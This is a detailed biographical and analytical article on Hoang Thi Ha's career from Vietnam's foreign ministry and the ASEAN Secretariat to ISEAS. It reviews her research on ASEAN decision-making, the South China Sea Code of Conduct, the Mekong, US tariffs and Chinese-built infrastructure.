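# Hoang Thi Ha: career from the ASEAN Secretariat to ISEAS

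## Training, Vietnam's foreign ministry and nine years at the ASEAN Secretariat

Hoang Thi Ha is a Vietnamese analyst of Southeast Asian politics. She works in Singapore as Senior Fellow and Co-coordinator of the Regional Strategic and Political Studies (RSPS) Programme at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (ISEAS). Much of her writing concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the intergovernmental body of the region's eleven states. Before becoming a researcher, she was an official in Vietnam's foreign ministry and then, for nine years, at the ASEAN Secretariat, the permanent office in Jakarta that supports ASEAN's meetings, drafts documents and tracks how members carry out decisions.

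Singapore's parliament set up ISEAS in 1968 as the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies. It is a statutory board, a public body with its own founding act, under the Ministry of Education. It was renamed in 2015 after Yusof Ishak, Singapore's first president. Its researchers work in three regional programmes (economics; strategy and politics; society and culture), in programmes on single countries, and in a few specialised centres. Hoang worked in the ASEAN Studies Centre, which opened in 2008 and studies ASEAN as an organisation, before joining the RSPS Programme.

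### ASEAN and its Secretariat

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. ASEAN's website lists the later members as Brunei (1984), Vietnam (1995), Laos and Myanmar (1997), Cambodia (1999) and Timor-Leste (26 October 2025). Vietnam had been a member for less than a decade when Hoang joined its foreign ministry in 2004, and ASEAN had ten members throughout her official career.

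The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, which the leaders of the ten member states signed in Singapore in November 2007, sets out ASEAN's rules. Heads of state or government meet twice a year as the ASEAN Summit, the supreme policy-making body. Their foreign ministers form the ASEAN Coordinating Council, where they prepare the summits and coordinate how their decisions are carried out. The chair rotates annually among the members in alphabetical order, and the government holding it presides over the Summit, the ministerial councils and the Committee of Permanent Representatives, which consists of the members' ambassadors to ASEAN in Jakarta.

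ASEAN makes decisions by "consultation and consensus", a phrase its Charter does not define. In practice, officials revise a text until no government objects, so one firm objection can hold up a statement that all the others want. ASEAN has no majority vote to break a deadlock. If consensus fails, the Summit may choose how the decision will be made, but the Summit includes the government that objected. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit. The Charter allows some members to go ahead with an economic commitment while others wait (the "ASEAN Minus X" formula), but only if all members first agree to this.

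ASEAN's foreign ministers created the Secretariat on 24 February 1976 to help the organisation's bodies work together more efficiently. It began with eight posts, from Secretary-General to public information officer. ASEAN dates the rank Hoang later reached, Assistant Director, to 1989, when the Secretariat gained nine such posts. At a 1992 summit in Singapore, ASEAN's leaders introduced open recruitment of professional staff and widened the Secretary-General's mandate to "initiate, advise, coordinate and implement" ASEAN activities.

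The Charter gives the Secretariat less power than the word "initiate" suggests. The Secretary-General attends meetings, monitors how members carry out agreements, reports to the Summit once a year, and presents ASEAN's views to outsiders within guidelines that the members have approved. The Secretariat also interprets the Charter when a member asks it to, under a procedure that the foreign ministers write. It has no vote and cannot compel a government to do anything. Its staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, so a Vietnamese national who works there does not answer to Hanoi. Member governments also undertake not to try to influence the staff.

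The Secretariat is also limited by money. Members pay equal shares of its budget, so Laos contributes as much as Singapore, and the total can rise only as far as the least willing member will accept. The Jakarta Post's *No reforms for ASEAN anytime soon* (2017) put the 2016 budget at US$20 million, or about US$2 million from each of the ten members. The Secretariat had to organise more than 1,000 meetings a year with that sum and around 300 staff. *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 6*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, also gives a figure of around $20 million and treats it as too little for the work.

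Custom also limits what Secretariat staff can do. *ASEAN 55th anniversary*, a commentary on the ISEAS website Fulcrum, calls the member governments the "political master" and the Secretariat the "servant". Staff bring facts to meetings and keep their opinions to themselves. They may support a member's view but not criticise it, and their meeting reports do not single out any government, so no written record shows who objected to what. The Secretariat's own job advertisements describe it as the future "nerve centre" of the ASEAN Community. Both descriptions are partly right, because the staff make none of the decisions but learn a great deal about how they are made by preparing every paper and attending every meeting.

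### From Hanoi to Jakarta

The record of Hoang's years inside this system is short, and its main source is one paragraph in her ISEAS staff profile, *Ms Hoang Thi Ha*. She holds an MA in International Relations from the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, the foreign ministry's university in Hanoi. She joined the ministry's ASEAN Department in 2004. She then worked at the ASEAN Secretariat for nine years, and her last post there was Assistant Director, Head of the Political Cooperation Division.

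APLN, a network of former leaders, officials and scholars who work against nuclear weapons, carries almost the same paragraph on its members' page *Hoang Thi Ha*, as do ChinaFile, an online magazine, and CSIS Indonesia, a research institute in Jakarta. The four pages share a text, so they count as one piece of evidence. Nothing in the text looks doubtful, and an employer's profile is a normal source for a career of this kind, though it usually rests on what the employee has supplied. None of the versions cites a ministry or Secretariat document, and they all leave the same gaps.

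The only year in the paragraph is 2004. ISEAS does not say when Hoang took her degree, how long she stayed in the ministry, what rank she held there, or when she arrived in Jakarta. Adding nine to 2004 would not reliably give the year she left the Secretariat, because "then moved on" shows only the order of events.

Hoang had left the ASEAN Secretariat by 8 September 2016, when the Singapore newspaper *TODAY* published an article she wrote (Hoang 2016). ISEAS's notice of the article lists her as a Fellow at the ASEAN Studies Centre but does not show how long before then she had left the Secretariat.

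There is also little detail about her duties at the ministry. The ASEAN Charter, which came three years after she joined, gives some idea of what ASEAN work inside a member government involves. It requires each member to run a national secretariat that prepares the country for ASEAN meetings, keeps records, and coordinates domestic work on what ASEAN leaders have agreed. When Hoang moved to the ASEAN Secretariat, she went from a job protecting one country's interests to an office whose staff must serve all the members.

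### The work of a division head

ISEAS gives her final title but doesn't describe the job's duties. The closest description is an advertisement for a very similar post, the ASEAN Secretariat's *Assistant Director/Head of Political Cooperation Division 1*, with a closing date of 26 March 2024. It postdates her service by more than seven years, and the division's duties may have changed since, so it is only indirect evidence of what she did.

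The head of the division reports to the Director of the Political and Security Directorate, who reports to a Deputy Secretary-General. The head approves staff tasks, appraises performance and manages the division's money. The other duties correspond fairly closely to the stages of an ASEAN decision.

Member governments and ASEAN bodies ask the division for discussion papers and for first drafts of statements, declarations and plans of action. For formal agreements, the division works with the Secretariat's lawyers. The governments then negotiate the draft and adopt it in their own names, without naming the drafter. The division also advises on policy and procedure. Because ASEAN runs on consensus, procedural advice can matter as much as policy advice, since delegations often need to know what earlier meetings accepted and which body has to clear a text next.

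The division head attends and services the ASEAN Summit, the Coordinating Council of foreign ministers, the Committee of Permanent Representatives with its working group, and the Joint Consultative Meeting, where senior officials from ASEAN's political, economic and socio-cultural branches deal with matters that involve all three. According to the advertisement, the division head also checks the reports, press releases, joint statements and speeches that come out of these meetings.

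Afterwards the division monitors and reports on what has happened to the outcomes of the Summit and the other bodies, and keeps the document databases current. It also helps to update Annex 1 of the Charter, the official list of ministerial bodies, which the Secretary-General can amend on the ambassadors' recommendation without a formal treaty amendment. The latest change in the January 2026 reprint of the Charter (ASEAN, 2007) is dated 19 December 2025 and concerns a meeting of the members' prosecutors and attorneys-general.

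The ASEAN Secretariat's *Assistant Director, Political Cooperation Division 1* (2018), an earlier advertisement for the same post, lists nearly the same duties, often in the same words. The 2024 version adds the working group on Timor-Leste's membership and requires six years of high-level experience instead of eight. Both require a postgraduate degree in international relations or a related subject, which Hoang has, and both offer a fixed three-year contract. Because the job barely changed in six years, it is more likely that Hoang did something similar, but she left before the 2018 advertisement, so it cannot confirm this.

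It is unclear which division she headed. Her profile names the Political Cooperation Division without a number, but the chart from the ASEAN Secretariat (2022) shows a Political Cooperation Division 1 and a Political Cooperation Division 2 under a structure that took effect on 1 January 2016. The missing number is weak evidence that she left before the office had two divisions, because the Secretariat evidently dropped the number at times. Its advertisement for the post one level up, *Director, Political and Security Directorate* (2019), also refers to "the Political Cooperation Division" in the singular.

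That 2019 advertisement describes a wider range of work than the advertisements for Division 1. Besides the Summit and the ambassadors' committee, the political cooperation staff serve the regular meetings of foreign ministers and senior officials. They also support cooperation under the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, write information papers on emerging political issues, and assist the negotiations between ASEAN and China on a Code of Conduct in the South China Sea, a subject on which Hoang later published research. If a single division did all of this in her day, its head would have known the work first-hand. No source records that she handled these matters, however, and the 2019 advertisement covers staff who by then worked in two divisions.

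It is even harder to establish whether Hoang also worked on external relations, meaning ASEAN's dealings with outside powers and organisations. None of the biographies mentions it. The 2016 chart places the subject under a separate External Relations Directorate with three divisions, which suggests that it was outside the remit of a political cooperation head. But Hoang had left no later than about eight months after that structure took effect, so at least eight of her nine years fell under an earlier arrangement. The Secretariat has also organised this work differently before. After a review in 1999, it kept external relations and programme coordination in one bureau. Her profile names only her last post, which implies that she held others. Any of them could have involved outside partners, and so could the political post if it included the talks with China.

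## Research at the ASEAN Studies Centre, to 2021

Hoang was at the ASEAN Studies Centre by September 2016, though none of her biographies says when she joined. By 5 January 2018, when ISEAS recorded her for its fiftieth anniversary, she was the Centre's Lead Researcher for political and security affairs. She still had that title on 19 May 2021, according to the notice of an article by Hoang and Seth (2021). By 24 November 2021 she was also Co-coordinator of the RSPS Programme, according to her byline in Hoang (2021), a paper on ASEAN's partnership with China. She probably took up this second post between those two dates.

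Hoang also helped edit ASEANFocus, a magazine of short analyses, figures and interviews that the Centre launched in 2015 for readers outside the field. The August 2019 issue, *ASEAN in Action* (2019), lists her as production editor under Tang Siew Mun, the Centre's head and the magazine's managing editor. It has interviews with three former Secretaries-General of ASEAN and with Syed Hamid Albar, a former Malaysian foreign minister. Albar explains how the East Asia Summit, which brings ASEAN's leaders together with those of outside powers, came to include India, Australia and New Zealand. The Albar interview names no interviewer and the editorial is unsigned, so it is unclear how much of the issue Hoang wrote.

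### The State of Southeast Asia survey

The Centre also runs a yearly survey of what people in and around policy-making think about the region. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Tang, Hoang and colleagues, 2020), published in January 2020, reports on the survey's second edition, and Hoang is the second of the report's five authors. In March, she and Glenn Ong, a colleague at the Centre, published *Surveying ASEAN's Horizons*, a paper on the main findings, in the ISEAS Perspective series (ISEAS, 2020).

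ISEAS collected 1,308 responses online between 12 November and 1 December 2019. Respondents had to be Southeast Asian nationals with adequate knowledge of regional affairs, which the Centre inferred from their jobs in research, business and finance, the public sector, civil society or the media.

This is purposive sampling, in which researchers look for people who fit a description instead of drawing them at random from the population, as an ordinary opinion poll does. Without a random sample, they cannot calculate a margin of error, and ISEAS warns that its findings do not represent Southeast Asian opinion in general. Inquirer's *A survey of Asean thought-leaders* (2021), a column in a Philippine newspaper, makes the same point about the next edition, which had 1,032 respondents. The columnist had been invited to take part but was too busy.

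The survey is better evidence of what well-informed professionals think than of what the public thinks. Comparisons between years need some care too. The 2020 edition repeated 18 questions from 2019 among its 58, but a shift of a few points could come from a change in who answered. Tang (2020), in *Is "Not Taking Sides" a Viable Option for ASEAN?*, gave these figures for the two years:

| Share of respondents who | 2019 | 2020 |
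|---|---|---|
| named China as the most influential economic power in the region | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| named China as the most influential political and strategic power | 45.2% | 52.2% |
| named the US as the most influential political and strategic power | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| had little or no confidence that China would "do the right thing" for the world | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| had little or no confidence in the US as a strategic partner | 34.6% | 47.0% |
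| had some or full confidence in the US as a strategic partner | 31.9% | 34.9% |
| thought China wanted to make Southeast Asia its sphere of influence | 45.4% | 38.2% |

Of the people who ranked China first in political and strategic influence, 85.4% were worried about that influence, and 71.9% of those who ranked it first in economic influence were worried about its economic influence. The South China Morning Post's *Southeast Asia's anxiety and disillusionment with US and China deepen* (2020) quoted the report's statement that "recognising China's power is not the same as accepting the new reality".

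The results for the United States are less clear than the headline fall in confidence suggests. The shares of people with and without confidence in it both rose, because the share who took neither view fell from about a third to 18%. Most, but not all, of those who formed a view seem to have decided against Washington. Japan was the most trusted major power, at 61.2%.

Asked which side ASEAN should choose if it had to align with one of the two rivals, 53.6% of respondents chose the United States and 46.4% chose China. Radio Free Asia's *SE Asia Survey Shows Narrow Preference for United States amid US-China Rivalry* (2020) led with that result. But most respondents in seven of the ten countries chose China, from 52% in Indonesia to 73.9% in Laos. Only the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam favoured the United States, so the regional total depends heavily on how many people answered there and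 how large the majorities were. Few respondents wanted ASEAN to choose a side at all. Asked how it should respond to the rivalry, 48% preferred that it strengthen its resilience and unity, and 31.3% preferred that it not take sides.

### The South China Sea and the Code of Conduct

Much of the distrust of China comes from disputes over the South China Sea, the subject of Hoang's longest study from these years. Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam have claims there that conflict with China's, over who owns islands and reefs and who may fish and drill in the surrounding waters. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives a coastal state rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. China claims most of the sea, including waters within its neighbours' 200-mile zones, on the basis of a "nine-dash line" on its maps.

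In 2016 an international tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China's claim to historic rights inside the nine-dash line was void. *Code of Conduct in South China Sea*, from the Vietnamese police newspaper CAND, says the line encloses 80% of the sea. China rejects both the award and the tribunal's jurisdiction. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Award* treats this rejection as a warning for the current talks, because even governments that have signed the same treaty may disagree about how its dispute procedures work.

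ASEAN and China began negotiating rules of behaviour in 2000. In 2002 they signed the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, which sets out general principles but does not address the territorial questions. The Declaration was also meant to lead to a Code of Conduct that would help prevent and manage incidents at sea. Consultations on the Code started in September 2013 and produced a one-page framework in August 2017.

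A single draft followed in August 2018. According to IMOA's *A Closer Look at the ASEAN-China Single Draft*, it ran to 19 pages and used coloured text to distinguish the agreed framework, the consolidated wording and the contributions of each of the 11 governments. It was closer to a collection of positions than an agreement. VnExpress' *China, ASEAN make symbolic progress on sea dispute* reported that China's contributions included a proposal to restrict joint military exercises. The parties finished a first reading in mid-2019.

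In *From Declaration to Code* (2019), Hoang argues that throughout this process China refused any legally binding instrument that would limit its freedom of action, and kept extending its control at sea while it negotiated. But its growing power changed its methods. It became more willing to undermine ASEAN's unity, pressed its claims harder, and used trade and investment to win the acquiescence of individual members. Hoang notes that other claimants also changed the situation at sea, but attributes most of the change to China.

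She therefore saw China's greater interest in the Code after 2016 as tactical. She predicted that the talks might end in a non-binding political document with a general scope and little effect on anyone's behaviour. She named four points on which the two sides would struggle to agree: the area the Code covers, the acts it prohibits, its legal status, and how to settle disputes.

That prediction has held up fairly well. China's premier, Li Keqiang, said in November 2018 that he hoped to conclude the Code within three years, as *From Declaration to Code* records, but none was concluded in that time. Robert Beckman, a law-of-the-sea specialist, reaches a similar view of the problem of scope from the legal side (Beckman 2025). China asserts "sovereign rights and jurisdiction" inside the nine-dash line but has not explained whether this means only rights to resources or wider rights that would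 also limit other states' freedom to use the waters. Beckman doubts that the parties can agree on language to settle this.

China's government is more optimistic. The Manila Times' *Will China, Asean set aside self interest to finalize COC?* reported that the Chinese embassy in Manila was confident of an agreement "as soon as possible". The Philippines wants to finish the Code while it chairs ASEAN in 2026, but the parties were still negotiating in the first half of the year, and it is unclear how much closer they have come since. Even a late and weak Code might be worth something if years of talks have taught the governments what to expect of each other at sea. In that case, Hoang's forecast about the text would not be wrong, but it would be a poor measure of the whole process.

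Hoang returned to the subject during the pandemic, which had stopped the talks. In *ASEAN and the South China Sea Code of Conduct* (2020), a commentary for Fulcrum, she argues that China values the negotiations mainly because they support the narrative that the region can manage its own problems, so outside powers should stay away. China wanted a Code with "regional characteristics", while Vietnam and several other coastal states wanted to tie it to UNCLOS, which applies everywhere.

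Her evidence comes from the wording of ASEAN documents, which she knew from her years at the Secretariat. Vietnam chaired ASEAN in 2020 and could put strong language about UNCLOS into the chair's statements, since these are the chair's own responsibility. The foreign ministers negotiate their joint communiqué among themselves, and it needs everyone's consent. Their officials spent two weeks on the September 2020 communiqué and finished it 36 hours after the meeting closed, with a text much like the previous year's. Hoang blames members who act "at China's bidding" although they have no coast on the South China Sea. She names no country here and offers no direct proof of Chinese instructions, so the slow drafting is better evidence that members disagreed than of why they disagreed.

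### China's "community of common destiny"

Hoang's other major work of 2019 is about the relationship China wants with ASEAN as a whole. Since 2013 China has proposed that the two build a "community of common destiny", which Chinese officials now usually translate as a "community with a shared future". Her article appeared in ISEAS's academic journal *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, Vol. 41/2 (August 2019).

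Hoang argues that the phrase stands for a deliberate strategy by China, which sees American influence in Southeast Asia declining and wants a smooth transition to a regional order with itself at the centre. She sees traces of the premodern system, in which China stood above its neighbours, in the proposal's expectations of "good behaviours" from smaller states. The proposal also treats a common future as inevitable because of geography, history and China's economic weight. She points out that these facts make Southeast Asian governments nervous, because a small country next to a very large one has reason to fear dependence. She expected ASEAN to continue deepening cooperation with China while keeping other powers involved.

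In her November 2021 paper, Hoang checks this against events. China had asked ASEAN for a "comprehensive strategic partnership", which sounded grander than the strategic partnership the two had held since 2003. ASEAN's members argued about the request for most of the year. Some wanted China to endorse the ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific, ASEAN's statement on regional order. Beijing dislikes the term "Indo-Pacific", which it associates with American efforts to contain China, but it endorsed the Outlook in the joint statement. President Xi Jinping also promised 150 million more vaccine doses, US$1.5 billion in development aid over three years and the purchase of US$150 billion of farm products over five.

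ASEAN agreed to the title but gave Australia the same one that month. It also avoided the words "elevate" and "upgrade", so that neither partner would seem to rank above the rest. Hoang adds that ASEAN had done this before with the title of strategic partner, which it gave first to China and, by 2020, also to Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, New Zealand, the US, Russia and the EU.

She calls the decision a "masterstroke" of hedging, which is too generous, because giving China and the US equal titles did not make the two relationships equal. By her own count, ASEAN had around 50 channels of sectoral cooperation with China and about 20 with the US. But the episode supports her narrower claim that ASEAN will take what China offers without accepting the rank China claims for itself.

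Others think China's language has achieved more. Global Neighbours (2025) concludes that narratives of good-neighbourliness and a regional community have "at least partially" helped bring China and ASEAN states closer, although it regards the South China Sea as the biggest obstacle between them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs goes much further, describing the shared future as an "international consensus" and China and ASEAN as a "natural community".

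ASEAN's official wording is less enthusiastic than that. At their 2024 summit with China, the leaders only "acknowledged" the vision and, in the same sentence, attributed it to China (ASEAN, 2024). Individual governments have been more receptive. Hoang wrote in 2021 that China had won over some mainland states, and Fulcrum's *Regional Responses to China's Community of Shared Future for Mankind* later counted seven ASEAN countries that had taken up the idea, not including Singapore. Her account of ASEAN's ambivalence therefore fits the organisation better than it fits most of its members.

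### Smaller groups and the Mekong

If ASEAN cannot agree on a problem, the members who care most about it can work together without the rest. Hoang and Malcolm Cook examined such minilateral arrangements, in which a few states cooperate outside a larger organisation, in their June 2020 paper *Beyond China, the USA and ASEAN*. They did not see them as a threat to ASEAN. They described ASEAN and its wider forums as "a flexible, responsive ecosystem" rather than a formal institution that works alone. Hoang (2022) quotes this passage in *Understanding the Institutional Challenge of Indo-Pacific Minilaterals to ASEAN*.

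Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines agreed on joint patrols in the Sulu and Celebes seas in 2016, on the sidelines of an ASEAN defence ministers' meeting. Such minilateral cooperation has been much harder in the South China Sea. The Philippines proposed a meeting of the four Southeast Asian claimants in 2014, but it never took place. Hoang attributes such failures to the claimants' disputes with one another and the priority they give to their own relations with China. Joanne Lin and Laura Lee, also of ISEAS, are more hopeful and have urged ASEAN states to extend minilateral cooperation to the South China Sea. They can point to successful patrols and power-trading projects, but none of these required a group of members to stand up to China.

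On the Mekong, however, Hoang thought ASEAN had left too much to smaller groups. The river flows from China through Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, and about 66 million people depend on its basin. In *The Mekong River Ecosystem in Crisis*, Hoang and Seth (2021) warn that dams, climate change, sand mining and deforestation have brought the river close to irreversible collapse. Water levels in 2019 were the lowest in more than a century. Vietnam's delta, which grows over half of the country's rice, receives about a third of the sediment it did in 2007.

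ASEAN has treated the Mekong's problems as a matter for the countries on the river. Hoang and her co-author Farah Nadine Seth, a research officer at the Centre, argue that the damage also affects the other members' food supplies, since the Mekong countries export rice to maritime Southeast Asia. As a precedent, they cite the smoke from Indonesian forest fires, which was also treated as a local matter until Singapore and Malaysia brought it to ASEAN in the 1990s. The members signed a treaty on it in 2002, and Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam were among the first to ratify it, although the worst of the smoke was elsewhere. Hoang and Seth think the maritime states should now support the mainland in return.

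They concede that the comparison has limits. Indonesia is a member of ASEAN and open to pressure from other members, whereas the Mekong's headwaters are in China, which had built 11 dams on them. ASEAN's action on haze has also not been very effective. Hoang interviewed officials from member states in 2020, when Vietnam was trying to put the river on ASEAN's agenda and mostly failing. Maritime members thought existing Mekong bodies were the right place for the subject. Some also feared losing outside money for their own sub-regional schemes, and most governments did not want to annoy Beijing or bring another great-power contest into ASEAN.

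Two pieces of evidence are weaker than the rest. Hoang and Seth cite a 2020 study, *Eyes on Earth*, which blamed Chinese dams for much of the water shortage downstream in 2019. They report that China disputed the findings and that the Mekong River Commission, an intergovernmental body, published a critique. They also cite the Centre's 2021 survey, in which 72.2% of respondents wanted ASEAN to take up Mekong issues, as a sign that "many Southeast Asians" are concerned. But its respondents were policy professionals, and the paper gives results for only six countries, leaving out Laos and Myanmar, which both lie on the river.

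## Programme co-coordinator, editor and commentator since 2022

Hoang probably moved to the RSPS Programme between May and September 2021. ISEAS gave her title as Fellow and Co-coordinator in its notice of an interview with her that went out on 10 September that year. She was still a Fellow in the notice of her article that the online magazine Think China republished on 14 June 2022. Another notice from ISEAS (2022), for an article republished on 2 August, gave her title as Senior Fellow, so she was probably promoted in those seven weeks.

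### The RSPS Programme and its publications

The programme studies political change within Southeast Asian states and the security of the region, especially its relations with the major powers. An undated ISEAS page lists Lee Sue-Ann as Coordinator and Hoang as Co-coordinator. Parts of the page are out of date, since it still refers to American policy "under the Biden administration", but Hoang had the same title in 2026.

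One of the listed projects covers the rivalry between China and the United States, another covers what Japan, India, South Korea and Australia do in the region, and a third covers maritime security, including piracy and the Code of Conduct talks. The programme also ran a project on the Philippines from 2019, partly funded by the Philippine government. That project became a separate ISEAS programme in April 2024.

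Hoang and Daljit Singh, a researcher in the programme, edited at least the 2022 and 2024 volumes of its yearbook, *Southeast Asian Affairs*. ISEAS has published the yearbook since 1974, and each volume reviews the past year's politics, economies and international relations for the region and country by country. Hoang is also on the editorial committee of *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, the programme's peer-reviewed journal, published three times a year.

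Most of her own recent writing is shorter and aimed at a wider audience. Fulcrum lists 71 articles under her name, including one on Japan's growing military strength, written with Eugene R.L. Tan, a research officer in the programme. She has written with Pham Thi Phuong Thao about the appeal of Chinese culture to young Vietnamese and about Vietnam's interest in China's model of a strong state that drives economic change. Think China republished her *How Communist Party of Vietnam achieves 'quantum leaps' in Vietnam-US relations* (2023). She also writes columns for the South China Morning Post. She does not appear to have written about artificial intelligence, which her colleague Kristina Fong has covered for ISEAS.

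### Southeast Asia and the second Trump administration

In January 2026 Hoang reviewed the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency in an ISEAS paper, which she adapted for Fulcrum as *Southeast Asia Navigates Trumpian Storms*. Her main claim is that a Southeast Asian country's value to Washington now depends on short-term and often commercial interests, as Trump defines them, rather than mainly on its usefulness in the contest with China. She argues that no government can therefore count on past favour.

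She first cites cuts in American aid. The administration closed USAID, the American development agency, and US assistance to the region fell by about 63% in 2025, to US$701 million. Mine clearance in Laos and Cambodia stopped, as did malaria and refugee health services in Myanmar, though some of this work later resumed. From 2015 to 2023 the United States had supplied 22% of Southeast Asia's humanitarian aid and 19% of its funding for environmental protection, mostly as grants.

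In April 2025, Trump threatened tariffs of between 44% and 49% on Myanmar, Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Vietnam negotiated its rate down to 20% and Cambodia to 19%. Hoang points out that these deals are not treaties. No legislature ratified them, they contain no enforceable way to settle disputes, and the US can raise tariffs again on trade, economic or security grounds. She concludes that, for trade with America, "the multilateral trading system has ceased to exist".

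Vietnam sold a record US$151.85 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, US$32 billion more than in 2024. Hoang attributes the increase partly to exporters rushing to ship before the new tariffs began in August, and adds that many local firms had to accept lower prices. Both points are reasonable, and they make 2025 a poor year for judging the tariffs' long-term effect.

Her main claim fits defence least well. The US restored US$500 million in military aid to the Philippines in March 2025, and a law that Trump signed in December sets aside another US$2.5 billion for 2026 to 2030, the largest US defence investment there since the Cold War. That money is hard to explain without the Philippines' position opposite China in the South China Sea. Hoang deals with this by separating Trump, who decides on tariffs and summits, from his cabinet, which has largely kept the previous policy towards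 China. Her claim is then persuasive about Trump's own decisions, but too broad as a description of American policy. Her comparison of Cambodia's tariff with that of Vietnam, the more strategically valued partner, also rests on a gap of only one percentage point.

Governments responded mainly by trying to please Trump and looking for other markets. Cambodia nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize, and Vietnam sped up approval of a Trump Organisation property project. Indonesia concluded a long-delayed trade agreement with the European Union. Several leaders also accepted vague commitments that each side could describe differently at home.

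Southeast Asian governments mostly bargained alone. Hoang argues that ASEAN had neither the cohesion nor the mandate to negotiate for them, and that each government hoped for better terms than its neighbours. She also argues that China has not simply taken the place of the US. China has not offered to absorb the exports that American tariffs discourage, and more Chinese goods have entered Southeast Asia, where they compete with local industries.

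### Joint statements and the failed communiqué of 2012

Five months later, Hoang wrote about what ASEAN could do about its own weakness. In *Rethinking ASEAN Cooperation: Fewer Words, More Action*, published in Fulcrum, she argues that ASEAN officials spend too much effort negotiating long statements and too little building anything members can use in a crisis.

Her main example is the foreign ministers' meeting in Phnom Penh in 2012, which ended without a joint communiqué because the ministers could not agree on how to express concern about China's behaviour in the South China Sea. Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, then spoke to his counterparts one after another and secured their agreement on six points. Hoang calls this a face-saving exercise that did little about the underlying division. Communiqués since then have consistently included the phrase "some ministers expressed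 concerns", which she thinks draws attention to the disagreement.

She was almost certainly working at the ASEAN Secretariat in 2012, because any nine consecutive years between 2004 and September 2016 include that year. She does not mention this in the article, so it contains no inside account of what went wrong.

Hoang also looks at other organisations, though she admits that their cases are not fully comparable with ASEAN's. In each year from 2023 to 2025, G20 finance ministers ended a meeting with a chair's summary because they could not agree on a communiqué. NATO cut its 2025 summit declaration to a short text, mostly about defence spending. These cases show that long texts have become harder to agree on, but she offers less evidence on whether they have also become less useful.

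Instead, she wants willing members to form groups around specific tasks and let others join when they are ready. She suggests regional fuel stockpiles, the planned ASEAN power grid, and arrangements to keep essential supplies moving in an emergency, modelled on a recent agreement between Singapore and New Zealand. She cites ASEAN's Covid-19 response fund and the Chiang Mai Initiative as evidence that it can do practical things. The initiative began as a network of currency swaps after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and grew into a US$240 billion arrangement to help members whose currencies come under attack.

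The country chairing ASEAN would have to change first, by no longer measuring its year by the number of declarations it issues. Hoang does not want to abolish joint statements. She concedes that they signal collective positions, keep members consulting one another, and allow for compromise. Her own work supports the first point, since her 2020 article on the Code of Conduct used the wording of ASEAN statements to show where members differed.

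The harder problem is that practical agreements can fail too. In 2026 Melinda Martinus observed on Fulcrum that smoke haze had returned to the region despite ASEAN's policies to combat it. Smaller groups would avoid some of the delay, but the Charter's "ASEAN Minus X" formula still requires every member's consent at the start. Hoang does not explain how her groups would get past that step or whether they would work outside the Charter.

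### What users think of Chinese-built infrastructure

China already provides much of the practical infrastructure that Hoang would like ASEAN to think about. Between 2000 and 2023 it gave or lent about US$163 billion to the region's lower- and middle-income countries, largely through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing projects abroad. Tan and Hoang asked people who use this infrastructure what they think of it, and published the findings in May 2026. Fulcrum published a shorter version, *How Southeast Asians Experience Chinese-Built Infrastructure*.

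They surveyed 1,134 people online between August and December 2025, asking them 29 questions, six of them open-ended. The survey covered an airport, an expressway and a set of eight bridges in Cambodia, the Jakarta–Bandung high-speed railway in Indonesia, the Laos–China railway, and a metro line in Hanoi.

About 90% of users rated the quality of almost all the projects as good or very good, and more than 75% thought the projects had improved their lives. For every project, more than half of users had a better impression of China after using it. Their answers diverged when Tan and Hoang asked about money and other possible partners.

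| Share of respondents who | Cambodia | Laos | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favoured Chinese companies for future large projects | nearly 90% | nearly 90% | 77.7% | 52% |
| feared that the Belt and Road could leave their country in debt to China | over 60% | 80.8% | over 60% | 49.2% |
| thought other countries built better infrastructure than China | over 80% | over 80% | 69.5% | 54.6% |
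| preferred a partner other than China | 86.0% | 77.6% | 46.6% | 79.7% |

Laos owed China a great deal before the survey, which helps explain its figure on debt. Its government had to borrow about US$1.9 billion from a Chinese state bank for its 30% share of the railway. Tan and Hoang put this loan at 2% of Laos's GDP, which must be a mistake, because it implies an economy of US$95 billion, several times its actual size. The correct percentage is higher and would strengthen their argument.

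In Vietnam, some respondents liked the metro but distrusted China because of the South China Sea and older conflicts. Tan and Hoang conclude that a good railway can improve China's image without removing security concerns. This conclusion fits Hoang's earlier view that dependence on a large neighbour makes governments nervous.

Nearly 90% of Cambodians wanted Chinese companies to build major projects, yet 86% preferred another partner, which is harder to explain. Tan and Hoang think respondents want a choice of partners, which is plausible. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would raise both figures. Japan was the most popular alternative in all four countries. The United States generally came second, although it builds hardly any transport infrastructure in the region. Many respondents must therefore have been comparing a railway they knew with America's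 reputation.

For their survey, Tan and Hoang sought out train users, so they heard little from people who cannot afford the trains or who lost land to them. They also asked respondents to recall how their opinion of China had changed, but had not measured it beforehand. The Fulcrum version omits how they found respondents and how many came from each country.

A few of the numbers are also worth checking. Vietnam's neutral or middle answer is 39.6% on three different questions, and Indonesia's is 29.5% on two. This may be coincidence, but it could also be a copying error. The broad contrast between Cambodia and Laos on one side and Vietnam on the other is large enough that such an error would not remove it.

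### The Lianyungang Forum

Hoang's 2026 article *How the Lianyungang Forum Packages China's Public-Security Diplomacy* is about a yearly conference in Lianyungang, a port in eastern China, where foreign police chiefs and interior ministers meet Chinese officials. She argues that the forum is meant to win acceptance for China's state-centred approach to public security and to spread Chinese security technology. She adds that Southeast Asian participation is increasing.

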